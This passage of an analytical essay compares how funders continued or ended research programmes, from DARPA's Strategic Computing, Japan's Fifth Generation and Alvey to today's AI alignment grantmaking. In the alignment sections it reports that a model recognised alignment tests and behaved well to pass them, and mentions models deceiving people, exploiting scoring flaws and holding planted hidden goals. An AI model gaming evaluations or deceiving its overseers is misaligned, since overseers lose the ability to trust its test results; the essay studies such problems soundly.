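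The pilot's assistant shows how a funder can damage a promising project without stopping it. Two teams, led by Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas, demonstrated their systems in March 1988. McDonnell Douglas did poorly, but Lockheed's system impressed observers. DARPA then told the air force to stop experimenting and produce something that could soon go into an existing aircraft. The decision was largely political, because a presidential commission had urged DARPA to develop more products for use in the field.

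Lockheed's engineers switched to safer technology, and in 1992 they delivered what officials called an "unqualified success". Captain Carl Lizza, an air force scientist on the project, considered it a failure. No such system had entered service by the end of the decade. Lizza had preferred the original research, so he may have judged the product harshly. Still, Roland and Shiman think the new instructions removed any chance of a worthwhile system, and the 1988 demonstration had given no technical reason for them.

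The naval system did better because its users helped to develop it. The navy installed an early version at its Pacific headquarters in 1986, and by 1987 the system took 90 minutes to do planning work that had taken staff 15 hours. DARPA could judge this project by whether naval officers relied on it, which was a stronger test than a staged demonstration.

### Cuts, redirections and a change of name

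The first large cuts to Strategic Computing had little to do with results. A deficit-reduction law and other cuts by Congress reduced the computing office's budget for the programme in 1986 by almost a third, from $123.5 million to $83.4 million. Stephen Squires, who managed the parallel-computer work, protected the prototype machines, cutting their budget by less than 4%, but cut the rest of his programme, including software and programming tools, by 86%. The machines later proved very hard to program for most purposes, so a cut that preserved the visible products may have made them less useful.

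Jack Schwartz, a mathematician from New York University, took over the computing office in November 1987. He thought AI might be possible in principle but that existing methods broke down on larger problems. He said that trying to achieve AI by spending more on those methods was like trying to row to the moon. Between 1987 and 1989 the office's combined budget for AI and robotics fell from $47 million to less than $31 million.

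Expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, were a main target of Schwartz's cuts. Several contractors were trying to build general-purpose software that could run an expert system on any subject, but they could not make its parts work together. Schwartz reduced funding for this work from $5.2 million in 1988 to $3 million by 1990. He had good grounds, since the software was meant to serve many applications but was not proving useful to them.

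He was selective. When Carnegie Mellon's researchers showed him three years of progress in speech recognition, autonomous driving and language, he told them that he "didn't see any new ideas". Yet he raised funding for speech recognition, where researchers were developing standard tests, and for the university's self-driving van. He also began paying for work on neural networks and machine learning. But much of his support went to parallel computing, a field he had done research in himself, so he too had a favourite among the competing projects.

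| Part of the programme | What happened |
|---|---|
| Martin Marietta's vehicle | Stopped in 1988 |
| Carnegie Mellon's van | Continued, with more money |
| Pilot's assistant | Redirected in 1988 towards a low-risk product |
| Naval battle management | Adopted by the navy |
| Expert-system software | Cut sharply |
| Parallel computers | Continued as "high-performance computing" |

In 1989 Squires drafted a plan for a second phase of Strategic Computing that treated machine intelligence as just one kind of software, but DARPA never released it. The agency instead moved the work on parallel computers and networking into a new government-wide programme for high-performance computing, aimed mainly at scientific calculation. Annual reports on Strategic Computing stopped after 1988, and the name disappeared from DARPA's budget in 1993.

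Moving money to the parallel computers was defensible, since several had worked and found buyers, but DARPA should have explained what had happened to the programme's original goal when it changed the programme's name. It never gave Congress a formal account of what the $1 billion had achieved, and Congress did not demand one. A write-off would have given later funders a record that expert systems and computer vision had disappointed, while speech recognition and language software had met or exceeded their targets.

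### The Fifth Generation

Japan's project relied much more heavily on a single idea, logic programming. Kazunori Ueda, who designed one of the project's programming languages, calls it the project's "central working hypothesis" in *Logic/Constraint Programming and Concurrency* (2018). A programmer writes facts and rules, and the computer answers a question by looking for a chain of rules that proves the answer. The ministry set up a research institute, ICOT, to build "parallel inference machines", on which many processors would do this reasoning at once.

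The hypothesis soon ran into difficulty. In Prolog, the best-known logic language, a computer that reaches a dead end goes back and tries another rule. This is hard to combine with running many processors at once. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022) describes how the researchers moved to languages with "committed choice". In these languages, each rule begins with a test, called a guard, and the computer commits to the first rule whose guard succeeds. That makes parallel work easier, but it removes the automatic search through other possibilities that was one of Prolog's main attractions.

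Changing the language was a reasonable response to what the researchers had learned. The special hardware was harder to defend because ordinary processors were improving quickly. Suppose, using invented figures, that a special machine takes four years to build and is designed to be ten times as fast as today's ordinary computers. If ordinary computers double in speed every 18 months, they will be about 6.3 times as fast by the time the special machine is finished, and it will be only about 1.6 times as fast as they are. A year later, they will have caught up. The ministry therefore needed to compare each planned machine with the ordinary computers that would be on sale when it was finished.

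The end of a stage was a natural time to make this comparison. After ICOT demonstrated its parallel work at a conference in 1988, the ministry began a final stage centred on prototype machines. It later extended that stage to four years, according to KubeDojo's *The Japanese Threat*. A stopping rule based on the cost of solving useful problems would probably have ended the special hardware sooner and let the language research continue on ordinary machines. DARPA soon made a similar correction in Strategic Computing, after buying researchers special computers for the AI language LISP just as the field was turning to general-purpose workstations.

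Foreign experts who assessed the project in 1992 were impressed. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised it for showing that logic could serve as a single framework for designing both machines and software. Another *FGCS Project Evaluation Report* ranked ICOT's work with the best in the world and cited a machine capable of 100 million logical inferences per second. But that figure measures how fast the machine ran logic programs, not whether they were the best way to do the legal, genetic and chip-design tasks on which ICOT tried them, or whether an ordinary computer could have done those tasks more cheaply.

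Kahaner (1993), in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*, reports a more restrained official verdict, that the project had met its objectives "to a certain extent" by March 1992, and says it closed a year later after further evaluation and improvement. The researchers adapted the main language to run on ordinary computers only in a two-year follow-on project, after the ministry had paid for both the language and the special machines through the main project. ICOT gave its software away before closing in March 1995.

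Whether the project failed depends partly on what it was for. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argue that commercial competitiveness "was never the goal" and that Japan was paying for basic research to benefit the world. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* says that the ministry started the project to boost Japan's computer industry. Carl Hewitt, a critic of logic programming, adds in *Inconsistency Robustness in Logic Programs* (2009) that the ministry hoped to overtake the United States and show that Japan could do more than copy. The aims were probably mixed, but a backer can excuse almost any result by later stressing the aim that is hardest to measure, as with Expo 86.

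Japan's earlier computer programmes had been easier to judge. Ray (1993), in *Government-Sponsored Collaborative Research to Promote Information Technology*, explains that when Japanese firms were catching up with IBM, the leading American computer maker, they could use its products as targets. Researchers working at the frontier had no rival's product to aim for.

### Alvey and the missing successor

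The British government set up the Alvey committee at the request of the computer industry, which was worried about foreign competition, a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1983). The resulting programme paid companies and universities to work together on research that was not yet close to becoming a product. About 50 firms were taking part by the end of 1984 (Hansard, 1984).

Ray, who worked on the official evaluation, reports that it found the programme largely met its technical targets and built lasting links between companies and universities, but did not make British industry noticeably more competitive. Market shares fell during the programme, and major firms passed wholly or partly into foreign ownership.

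That decline does not prove that the research was useless, because British firms might have done even worse without it. In *Look Back in Alvey*, Oakley argues that governments cannot build a high-technology industry by supporting research alone. He directed the programme until 1987, so he had an interest in reaching this conclusion, but it is plausible, since selling computers also takes capital, marketing and customers. Ministers would have ended Alvey if they had judged it by market share, though its record against its technical targets gave them a good case for renewing it.

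The British government had to decide whether to fund a successor to the Alvey computing programme before the official evaluators published their final report, which appeared in 1991, three years after Alvey was due to end. A committee of officials and academics formed in 1986 proposed spending another $1.5 billion, with $800 million for research and the rest for applications (Stansell, *U.K. Panel Seeks $1.5 Billion to Extend Alvey Computer Project*). The government did not fund a second programme on that scale, and British researchers relied more on Esprit, a European computing programme. A minister had already said that any decision would take European collaboration into account (Hansard, 1985).

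Ministers declined to renew Alvey without concluding that its research had failed. They may have reasonably preferred to share costs with other countries. But ending the programme affected good and bad projects alike, and an evaluation finished a year before the deadline would have helped ministers tell them apart.

### Ending an approach without defunding a field

A field includes all the approaches researchers might try, such as writing down experts' rules. The failure of one approach is evidence against the others only if they share whatever caused it to fail.

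Suppose a field could produce something worth $1 billion. Finishing work on its leading approach would cost $40 million, and disappointing results have cut its chance of success to 3%, so its expected payoff is $30 million. A smaller approach would cost $10 million and has a 2% chance, for an expected payoff of $20 million. The backer should stop the first and keep the second:

| Decision | Expected payoff minus remaining cost |
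|---|---|
| Continue both | $0 |
| End the leading approach only | +$10 million |
| End both | $0 |

A backer who concludes that "AI has failed" and ends both approaches loses the whole gain from stopping the worse one. But if the leading approach failed because computers were too slow for either method, and this lowered the smaller approach's chance of success below 1%, the backer should stop both, at least until computers improved.

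Schwartz blamed both slow computers and poor ideas. Poor ideas were a reason to try something different, but slow computers also cast doubt on neural networks, so funding a little neural-network research while cutting expert systems was consistent with both complaints. The cut to the total AI budget is harder to assess because it included the vehicle and other cancelled applications as well as research. Craig Fields, another senior DARPA official, later restored much of the money for basic AI research for 1991.

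The neural networks of 2026 can hold conversations, write software and prove difficult theorems. Their success shows that the field had enormous potential, and that a government which abandoned AI research altogether in 1988 would have made a serious mistake. But DARPA still had little reason to keep paying for expert-system software, or Japan to build more inference machines, because those projects would still have faced the problems researchers had already found.

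Spending Strategic Computing's $1 billion on neural networks would not necessarily have brought today's systems much sooner, since data and computing power were still scarce. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, concludes that the time "was not yet ripe" for many of the programme's goals. A modest, steady budget for several approaches would have kept researchers ready for better conditions at much lower cost. For example, a later version of Carnegie Mellon's van used neural networks, which Strategic Computing had largely discounted, and reached 62 miles an hour on the motorway.

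By DARPA's own estimate in 1988, Strategic Computing had helped about 100 people earn doctorates in computer science, and later approaches could use their skills. People can move to a new method more easily than a special-purpose machine can, which is another reason to keep funding able researchers after ending their projects.

### What kept the programmes going

National prestige mattered most in Japan. The government chose the name "Fifth Generation" to suggest creative, pioneering technology, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*. Dropping the central idea halfway would have embarrassed a ministry that wanted to show Japan could lead. But the ministry had also promised about ten years of support, so the project's full run is by itself weak evidence of escalation.

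Rivalry helped to start the other two programmes. Ray cites a count of about 20 national programmes that followed Japan's announcement, and argues that Western governments had overestimated earlier Japanese schemes, some of which had failed. A government that funds research because a rival does has a reason to continue for as long as the rival does, whatever its own researchers find, so each country's spending can justify the other's. Rivalry can also weaken quickly as a motive. By the end of the 1980s the Cold War was ending, and DARPA was stressing civilian as well as military uses of its technology.

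Contractors and politicians also had interests in these programmes. When a Senate committee proposed cutting $42 million from Strategic Computing's 1986 budget, a group of senators had the money restored, and Congress later reserved $12 million for a computing centre at Syracuse University. Industry was most closely involved in Alvey, which it had requested and helped to run, yet Alvey got no successor of similar size. Its supporters needed a new decision to continue the funding, whereas DARPA's managers could rename projects and move existing money between them.

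Publicity also put off at least one manager, Barry Leiner, who ran DARPA's research on computer networks. He kept that research out of Strategic Computing at first to avoid the attention and politics, so network researchers did not have to promise Congress a self-driving vehicle. In *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, a review of the programme's history, Bowen wonders what might have happened if the money had gone to networking instead of AI. Nobody in 1983 could have known how important the internet would become.

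## Judging research without sales, prices or outside investors

DARPA could see naval officers relying on its planning software, and Alvey's evaluators could look up British firms' market shares. A foundation that pays for alignment research has no customers or sales to look at. This lack of market feedback could lead nonprofit funders to escalate more than companies do, but it doesn't establish that they do.

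### The argument from missing feedback

That conclusion rests on four premises:

1. Markets give a company information about its projects that doesn't come from the people running them.
2. Bad news from the market eventually forces the company to act, because it runs short of money.
3. Foundations get no such information and face no such pressure.
4. Nothing else does the same work.

The claim about foundations is the easiest to defend. Candid's *How the Lack of Market Feedback Puts Foundations At Risk* points out that the only external measure of a foundation's success is whether it stays in good standing with the tax authorities and its home state. Beyond that, "accountability begins and ends with itself." The charities a foundation might fund are the closest thing it has to customers, and they have good reason not to complain openly. A foundation can make many bad grants without going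 out of business, but it still takes risks, because money lost on a bad grant could have paid for a good one. Philanthropy Daily, a website about charitable giving, therefore goes too far in arguing that grantmaking without consumers or competitors can't count as risk-taking.

The claims about companies are weaker. Market news often comes too late to help, as when a drug company spends eight years on trials before it sells anything, and bad news doesn't always force a decision. The small cancer-drug firms with plenty of cash kept developing weak drugs, while those that needed investors' money were more selective. A foundation with an endowment resembles the firms with plenty of cash, while its grantees, who must keep raising money, are more like those that needed investors.

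*Law Outside the Market*, an article in a Harvard law journal, argues that donors' intentions constrain foundations from outside. But those intentions limit what a foundation can fund and don't require the work to succeed. A foundation could fund ten years of failed alignment research and still follow the wishes of a donor who wanted to support that field.

Poor information makes a funder's decisions less accurate, but the result could be more good projects stopped early instead of more escalation. Education Next's *Education Philanthropists Should Walk the Walk on Accountability* describes donors who took up small high schools or classroom technology, then moved on when they lost faith or changed direction, leaving schools to deal with the aftermath. Weak feedback leaves funders free to quit as well as to continue, so it leads to escalation only if something else inclines them to continue,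 such as a programme officer's reputation or a friendship with the grantee.

The lack of a market is also part of the reason foundations exist. The Center for Effective Philanthropy's *Creative Destruction, Over-Simplification, and Assessing Philanthropy* makes this point in reply to two writers who wanted nonprofits to have something like capital markets. Its example is the Gates Foundation, which fights diseases that mostly affect people too poor to be profitable customers. Similarly, foundations would have little to add if AI developers' customers were willing to pay for all the alignment research the world needs.

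### Why alignment results are hard to score

Alignment researchers worry most about AI systems more capable than today's. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, explain that nobody can safely test such a system by putting it where it could do serious harm. Researchers instead rely on proxies, such as honesty tests, experiments on models they have deliberately made misaligned, and measurements of a model's internal activity. They must then judge how much these results reveal about the more capable system. In most sciences, later work exposes earlier mistakes, but in alignment research a company might release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

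*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests that alignment is probably hard if researchers struggle to stop current models from deceiving people or exploiting flaws in how the models' work is scored. It is probably easier if the researchers' fixes keep working as models grow.

Even a perfect score on such a test can mislead. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of AI models, explains that the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers partly suppressed that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. A funder that had paid for safer training and saw only the first figure would have considered the training a success.

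Researchers who report good results often admit this limit. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten kinds of failure that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure. It concedes that the measurements are only proxies for how models behave in use, and that it did not test whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks.

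A method that does well on current models may still be unlikely to work on much more capable ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a method has a 50% chance of working on today's models and, if it does, a 20% chance of also working on much more capable ones. Its overall chance is 10%. A successful test that raises the 50% to 90% raises the overall chance only to 18%, while a failed test that lowers the 50% to 10% cuts the overall chance to 2%. A failure today can therefore be a stronger reason to stop than a success is to continue. This assumes that methods that fail now won't work later, which would have been wrong for neural networks in the 1980s.

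Several encouraging results may also provide little more evidence than one would. Bowkis and colleagues warn that alignment studies share methods and assumptions, and that the people who interpret them share biases. Suppose a funder gives a project a 50% chance of being good, and each reviewer is twice as likely to praise a good project as a bad one. Praise from three reviewers raises that chance to 89% if they judge independently, but only to 67% if two of them are repeating the third.

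Funders, reviewers and grantees in this field often know one another. In September 2023 the chair of the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for AI safety, also worked at Open Philanthropy, according to *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (2023). A funder can learn things through such ties that no report contains, but the ties also make it harder to know how many separate opinions went into a decision.

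### How the field's funders decide

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, ran out of money in 2025. Its head then complained publicly that the field's five largest institutional funders judged applications informally, without written rubrics that assign points to stated criteria. Open Philanthropy mentioned doubts about the group's "political aptitudes" in its rejection letter but gave no scores or benchmarks. The Long-Term Future Fund's staff scored applications from −5 to +5 but had no written standard for what earned a given score.

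In reply, one grantmaker worried that applicants would chase whatever the rubric counted, for example by holding hundreds of pointless meetings with congressional staff. Another once wanted to estimate how much each grant reduced the risk of catastrophe, but came to think this was too difficult and that funders mostly had to rely on judgement. A third said that no functional fund used formal criteria, which is untrue, since many foundations and government agencies publish theirs. Open Philanthropy also published criteria, which it said it applied holistically.

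The complaint came from a rejected applicant and mostly concerned policy work, so it is limited evidence about alignment research. A rubric also can't supply missing information. A rubric works well for a homeless shelter, where an inspector can count the beds, but a funder can't count disasters averted. Still, a funder that writes down what it expects is less likely to change its standards later without noticing.

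A public dataset compiled in 2026 gives a rough picture of how often work in the field ends. It lists 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, including itemised grants worth about $764 million. Only three are closures: the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, OpenAI's Superalignment team and the FTX Future Fund. The fund collapsed with the cryptocurrency exchange behind it, and the OpenAI team disbanded after its leaders left, so neither closed because its research had failed. Another 11 are changes of direction.

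So few closures could be a sign of escalation, but the compiler warns that event counts reflect how much was recorded, not how much happened. A line of research can also disappear from the dataset while it thrives elsewhere. The last recorded event for reward modelling, which trains AI systems on human preferences, was in 2017, yet the method became standard in commercial AI. The dataset lists only about $1 million in grants for interpretability, the study of models' inner workings, which excludes what AI companies pay their own researchers. The dataset also has no separate field for grant recipients, so it can't readily show how often funders renewed grants after bad results.

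### Why a DeepMind team turned away from sparse autoencoders

Researchers in the field sometimes stop a line of work because of evidence. A sparse autoencoder is a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into many components, which researchers hope will each match a recognisable concept. In April 2024, scaling these tools to larger models was one of two main goals for Google DeepMind's interpretability team, but in 2025 the team made them a lower priority.

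Nobody had a list of the true concepts inside a model to check the components against. Lewis Smith, Sen Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the team reasoned that if the tools were ever going to help with ambitious goals, they should already help with something practical. They chose to test the tools on detecting harmful requests, including ones disguised by tricks that were not in the detector's training data. They expected a detector built from a few meaningful components to handle new tricks better than a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's internal activity.

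The result was the reverse. The linear probe scored above 0.999 on the new tricks, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The sparse detectors did nearly as well as the probe on familiar material but generalized less well to the new tricks. Training the autoencoders on more suitable data narrowed the gap without closing it.

Smith and colleagues called these results disheartening but "not enough to pivot on their own". Other groups had also reported poor results when using the tools to build detectors, remove knowledge from models or steer their behaviour. The clear successes were mostly in narrow or contrived settings. The team decided that uses for a major advance should be easier to find, and moved to other work for the time being. It did not conclude that the tools were useless, and later released a new set for other researchers.

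Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that the test was poor because even a perfect autoencoder might not have produced a better detector. He argued that the failure might have more to do with when interpretability helps than with this tool. Smith and colleagues partly agreed, writing that they were now less sure that even an ideal autoencoder should win. They had also used the autoencoders to find and remove misleading patterns in their data, which probably helped the rival method. The objection weakens the case based on that experiment, but the decision also drew on other groups' results.

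The team later thought it had been slow. It had spent much of 2024 improving the autoencoders' scores for accurately reconstructing a model's activity from a few components, but nobody knew what score would make the tools useful. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* calls this a case of "significant tactical errors" and says the team learned far more from practical tasks.

This is good evidence against the premise that only a market can make researchers change course, since Google's sales and share price played no part in the decision. It is weaker evidence about foundations, because the researchers made the change themselves and could do so without losing their salaries. A small nonprofit with a grant to study sparse autoencoders would have had more to lose from the same experiment.

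### MIRI's two changes of course

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is funded by donations, is closer to the case the argument describes. In 2017 it began looking for new foundations for building AI systems that would be easier to align than those built with ordinary machine learning. It kept most of this work private. In late 2019 it reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results.

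A year later, MIRI's director, Nate Soares, wrote in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. They thought the work was going too slowly given how soon very capable AI might arrive, and that trying to rescue it would take time away from finding a better plan. No failed experiment triggered the decision. Soares could not tell whether the theory was wrong, the problem was too hard or MIRI had done the work badly. Some staff left, while others kept trying to save parts of the project.

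Lack of money was not the reason MIRI stopped. Donors had given it about $6.4 million that year, roughly two-thirds of it from Open Philanthropy, and it decided not to hold its usual winter fundraiser. It expected to spend $6 million to $7.5 million the following year, about as much as before. Admitting failure therefore did MIRI relatively little harm, which probably made candour easier.

The episode reflects less well on the donors. They had supported MIRI through three years of work that outsiders mostly could not see, and MIRI itself announced the failure. If Soares had stayed hopeful, they would have had little independent evidence for stopping. In a comment on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee, giving a personal view, calls a failed research push "absolutely the right bet" and says it produced essentially nothing. This is apparently the same work, although the comment dates it to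 2020 and 2021. It may have been the right bet, but nobody outside MIRI can easily check.

MIRI's second change was larger. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Malo Bourgon announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. MIRI had become even less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time, partly because OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. It had also become more hopeful about policy and communication. An article by Yudkowsky calling for a halt to large AI training runs had been *Time* magazine's most-read page for a week, leading AI scientists had publicly warned of extinction, and US senators were asking experts how likely that was. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* also cites growing pessimism about research and growing hope for an international agreement.

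In terms of the continuation rule, *p* had fallen and *A* had risen. MIRI had to judge the fall in *p* largely for itself, but much of the evidence for the rise in *A* came from outside. One staff member disagreed with the decision, saying in the announcement that research was still MIRI's greater advantage in the longer run and that MIRI should do more technical work to support regulation. MIRI continued some research.

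Neither organisation needed market signals to decide to stop. However, both cases are public because the people involved chose to write about them, and researchers who carry on with a failing project have no reason to announce it.

### What could stand in for a market

**Use by AI developers** is the closest equivalent to a sale. A company that adopts a safety method commits its engineers' time to it, so adoption is harder to fake than praise. For example, Anthropic used safety methods in its audit of Sonnet 4.5, where it also compared rival methods. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Neel Nanda, 2025) says that simple steering of the model's internal activity worked better in that audit than more complex techniques.

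Developers mostly adopt what helps them now, so a method meant for much more capable systems may have no users yet. It can also be hard to trace who has benefited from research. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* defends the field against the charge that it has contributed little to AI's progress, citing a leading image classifier from 2013 and better designs for language models. These are real uses, but they made AI more capable, not necessarily safer.

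**Independent replication** can show whether a result is real. It helped the DeepMind team because other groups using different data had also found that simple probes usually beat sparse autoencoders. It can't show whether a result matters, since ten laboratories could confirm an improvement on a benchmark that has nothing to do with future systems. Replication may also become less independent as AI systems do more of the research, because, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, AI agents with the same training are likely to make the same mistakes.

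**Tests on tasks set beforehand** can force a decision if the researchers have said what failure would mean. The DeepMind team asks whether success on a task would change its mind about the larger goal. For open-ended work, it sets a time limit and tries to find out within about two weeks whether an idea shows promise. It also warns against trusting any one task too much. For example, a lie detector that works only when a model writes "I should lie now" could pass its test but fail to detect a model that deceives more carefully.

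Some tests have an answer that the researchers taking them don't know. In an experiment by Marks and colleagues, one team trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers tried to discover it. Outsiders can score this kind of test without trusting anyone's opinion of the method, which makes it one of the better substitutes for a market. However, a planted goal may be easier to find than one that arises by itself.

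Short tests could also end slow but important work. One researcher replied to the DeepMind team that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, least of all within ten years. The team accepted that undirected research might produce the largest breakthroughs and thought some researchers in the field should pursue it. But the team believed many researchers already spend too long on unproductive ideas.

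**A second funder's willingness to pay** can help test a research project, as an outside investor's does for a start-up, but only if the second funder decides independently. In 2020, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave MIRI $903,000 alongside Open Philanthropy's $4.4 million. MIRI's leaders lost hope in their main project that same year. The fund may have valued MIRI's other work, but its grant was not evidence that the main project was going well. A second funder also has to judge from only what the grantee shows it.

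Independent second opinions may now be easier to find. Until about 2020, most grants in the 2026 dataset came from philanthropists, above all Open Philanthropy. Since 2023 governments have committed large sums, including about $159 million through Britain's AI Security Institute, although some of these figures are announced budgets rather than money paid out. Venture capitalists have also put about $268 million into safety and security start-ups, so part of the field now has outside investors. One start-up, Goodfire, raised $50 million for interpretability. Its investors will find out whether customers want its tools, but it could prosper by helping companies debug today's models without making later ones safer.

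## Which practices suit funders of alignment research

Alignment funders must decide on renewals without a market to guide them, and the sums involved are growing fast. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to AI safety, security and building the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). No published study appears to have measured how often alignment funders keep paying for failing work, but their own documents show how they make decisions.

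### How funders decide on further money

Coefficient Giving wants to move quickly because its staff think AI could transform society within a few years. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it, and one $10 million grant took 12 days from the first conversation. Coefficient Giving committed $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, at the outset. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is due to get a renewal of $68 million over three years, more than double what it received from the funder over the previous four.

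The organisation lacks staff time more than money. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post, its staff say that they focus especially on expanding the grantees that perform best. In the comments, they say that some good grantees are waiting for a renewal because nobody has time to investigate them. Finding a founder and starting a new organisation takes far more staff time per dollar than renewing an old grant. A shortage of staff can therefore cause both kinds of error. A busy grantmaker may renew a familiar project because it is the quickest way to use the budget, while a better one runs out of money waiting for a decision.

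The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) manages its grants more closely. Its Alignment Project pools money from governments, companies and foundations. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications, of which the institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Total funding is £27 million, and most grants are between £50,000 and £1 million. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* says that the fund pays monthly in arrears, after teams report on their milestones.

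Projects funded by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) also have a formal review every month. After each review, DSIT's *Grant Funding Agreement* allows the department to continue the grant, raise or cut it, redefine its performance measures or end it. Either side can also end the agreement for any reason with 30 working days' notice.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), financed by the technology investor Jaan Tallinn, makes grants in two stages. First, about 40 people, whom SFF calls "speculators", make quick grants from a combined budget of about $20 million. An applicant who receives one is guaranteed consideration in the main round, where evaluators rank projects and donors choose which evaluators to follow.

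The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026 after making more than 820 grants worth almost $35 million. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) explains that the fund's managers had better uses for their time and found unusual grants legally complex. They did not say the grants had failed. Lundin (2026), in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, describes a successor that is meant to be "tolerant of failure" and will publish quarterly reports on what it funds and why. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) says the new fund has agreed to an outside evaluation in early 2027.

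| Funder | First grant | Further money | Check on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Varies, up to $160 million | Renewals, especially for the best performers | One approver besides the investigator |
| UK AISI | Usually £50,000 to £1 million, paid monthly | Possible but not guaranteed | Independent panel before the award |
| SFF | Quick grant from a speculator | Main round, taking six to eight months | Several evaluators |
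| Transformative AI Fund | Usually $10,000 to $150,000 | Mostly left to larger funders | Public reports and an outside evaluation |

### Small first grants

A small first grant is useful when it costs much less than the full project, its result helps predict whether the rest will succeed, and the funder has money ready for the second stage. A first test of an alignment idea often costs much less than the full project, because a few people can run it on existing models. Its result is only partly predictive, since a failure on today's models is often stronger evidence than a success. A successful pilot therefore justifies a larger grant but not an enormous one.

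Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) describes a success from its programme that lets chosen individuals direct donors' money. In 2023, four of them gave $143,000 to start a research group called Timaeus, which eventually merged with Resolution, the recipient of the $160 million. Manifund, which was raising money at the time, argues that a few such successes can prove the programme's value, but that would also require a count of the failures and their cost. A proper assessment would follow all 331 grants, worth $5.1 million, listed in Manifund's *Where regrantors give*.

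Starting small also causes delay, so the rule for waiting introduced with Lilly's Chorus unit applies here. If the second stage costs $10 million and the pilot has a 50% chance of going well, waiting for its result is worthwhile as long as delaying a successful project would cost less than $10 million. If the chance is 90%, the limit falls to about $1.1 million. Coefficient Giving's large early commitments are therefore easiest to defend for teams with strong records and hardest for untested ideas.

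The second stage of funding must also arrive on time. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) says its main rounds take six to eight months, so a team with six months of funding could run out of money before it hears back. UK AISI announced that applications for another round would open in summer 2026, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* later said a similar programme was unlikely that year. Teams from the first round may find money elsewhere, but if good results don't lead to more funding, a small first grant only pays for a short project.

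### Milestones as questions

ARPA-E's milestones suited research with clear intermediate targets. Some alignment research has such targets, but many of the obvious ones, such as publishing two papers, measure activity, and a team can meet them with a method that doesn't work. A milestone written as a question, such as "Does this method find hidden goals that a simpler one misses?", is more useful because either answer helps the funder decide whether to continue. The team meets the milestone by answering the question properly, even if the answer is no.

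For this to work, the funder and the team need to agree beforehand on what would count as an answer, and somebody outside the team must be able to check it. The DSIT agreement has space for milestones and how to measure them, so a funder could put questions there without changing the contract. A greater obstacle is that only the department may change the work, so a team that discovers in its third month that it asked the wrong question needs permission to change it.

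Researchers can also choose easy questions or compare their method with a weak alternative. The funder should therefore check beforehand that at least one possible result would lead it to end the grant.

### A new decision-maker or a second funder

Giving the renewal decision to someone new worked best where the first decision-maker was withholding bad news that records could confirm. Alignment funders can get such records from experiments with agreed tests, but less easily from theory, where a newcomer may have to rely on the same experts as the original grantmaker. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) describes a partial version of this practice, in which a staff researcher helps each shortlisted team improve its proposal but does not sit on the final panel, "to avoid advocacy bias". After the award, however, the same researcher typically holds monthly calls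 with the team. The institute could have the panel decide again when a team asks for more money.

Independent reviews cost money, and reviewers can make mistakes. Suppose a funder spends $15,000 reviewing each of 100 renewals of $1 million each, ten of which would produce nothing. If the reviewers stop five of these ten, they save $5 million. If they also stop two good projects, each worth $1 million more than it costs, they lose $2 million. After subtracting $1.5 million for the reviews, the funder gains $1.5 million. If the reviewers stopped four good projects instead of two, the funder would lose $500,000. Reviewers therefore need enough time and expertise to recognise good work, and it makes sense to use them first on the largest renewals.

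Requiring an outside co-funder works only if several funders know the subject and decide independently. The figures in *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), many of them estimates, imply that Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the money from the listed funders in 2025 and will supply about 56% in 2026. The field is becoming less dependent on one source, but a strict co-funding rule would still end good projects that no other funder had time to examine.

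Funders that appear separate may also not be independent. Dustin Moskovitz is one of Coefficient Giving's main donors and also contributes to Lightcone Commons, a new scheme that uses SFF's method of choosing grants, so support from both could partly be his money. OpenAI announced £5.6 million for the Alignment Project in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, but the company does not influence which projects receive it, so its funding does not add a second opinion on any project.

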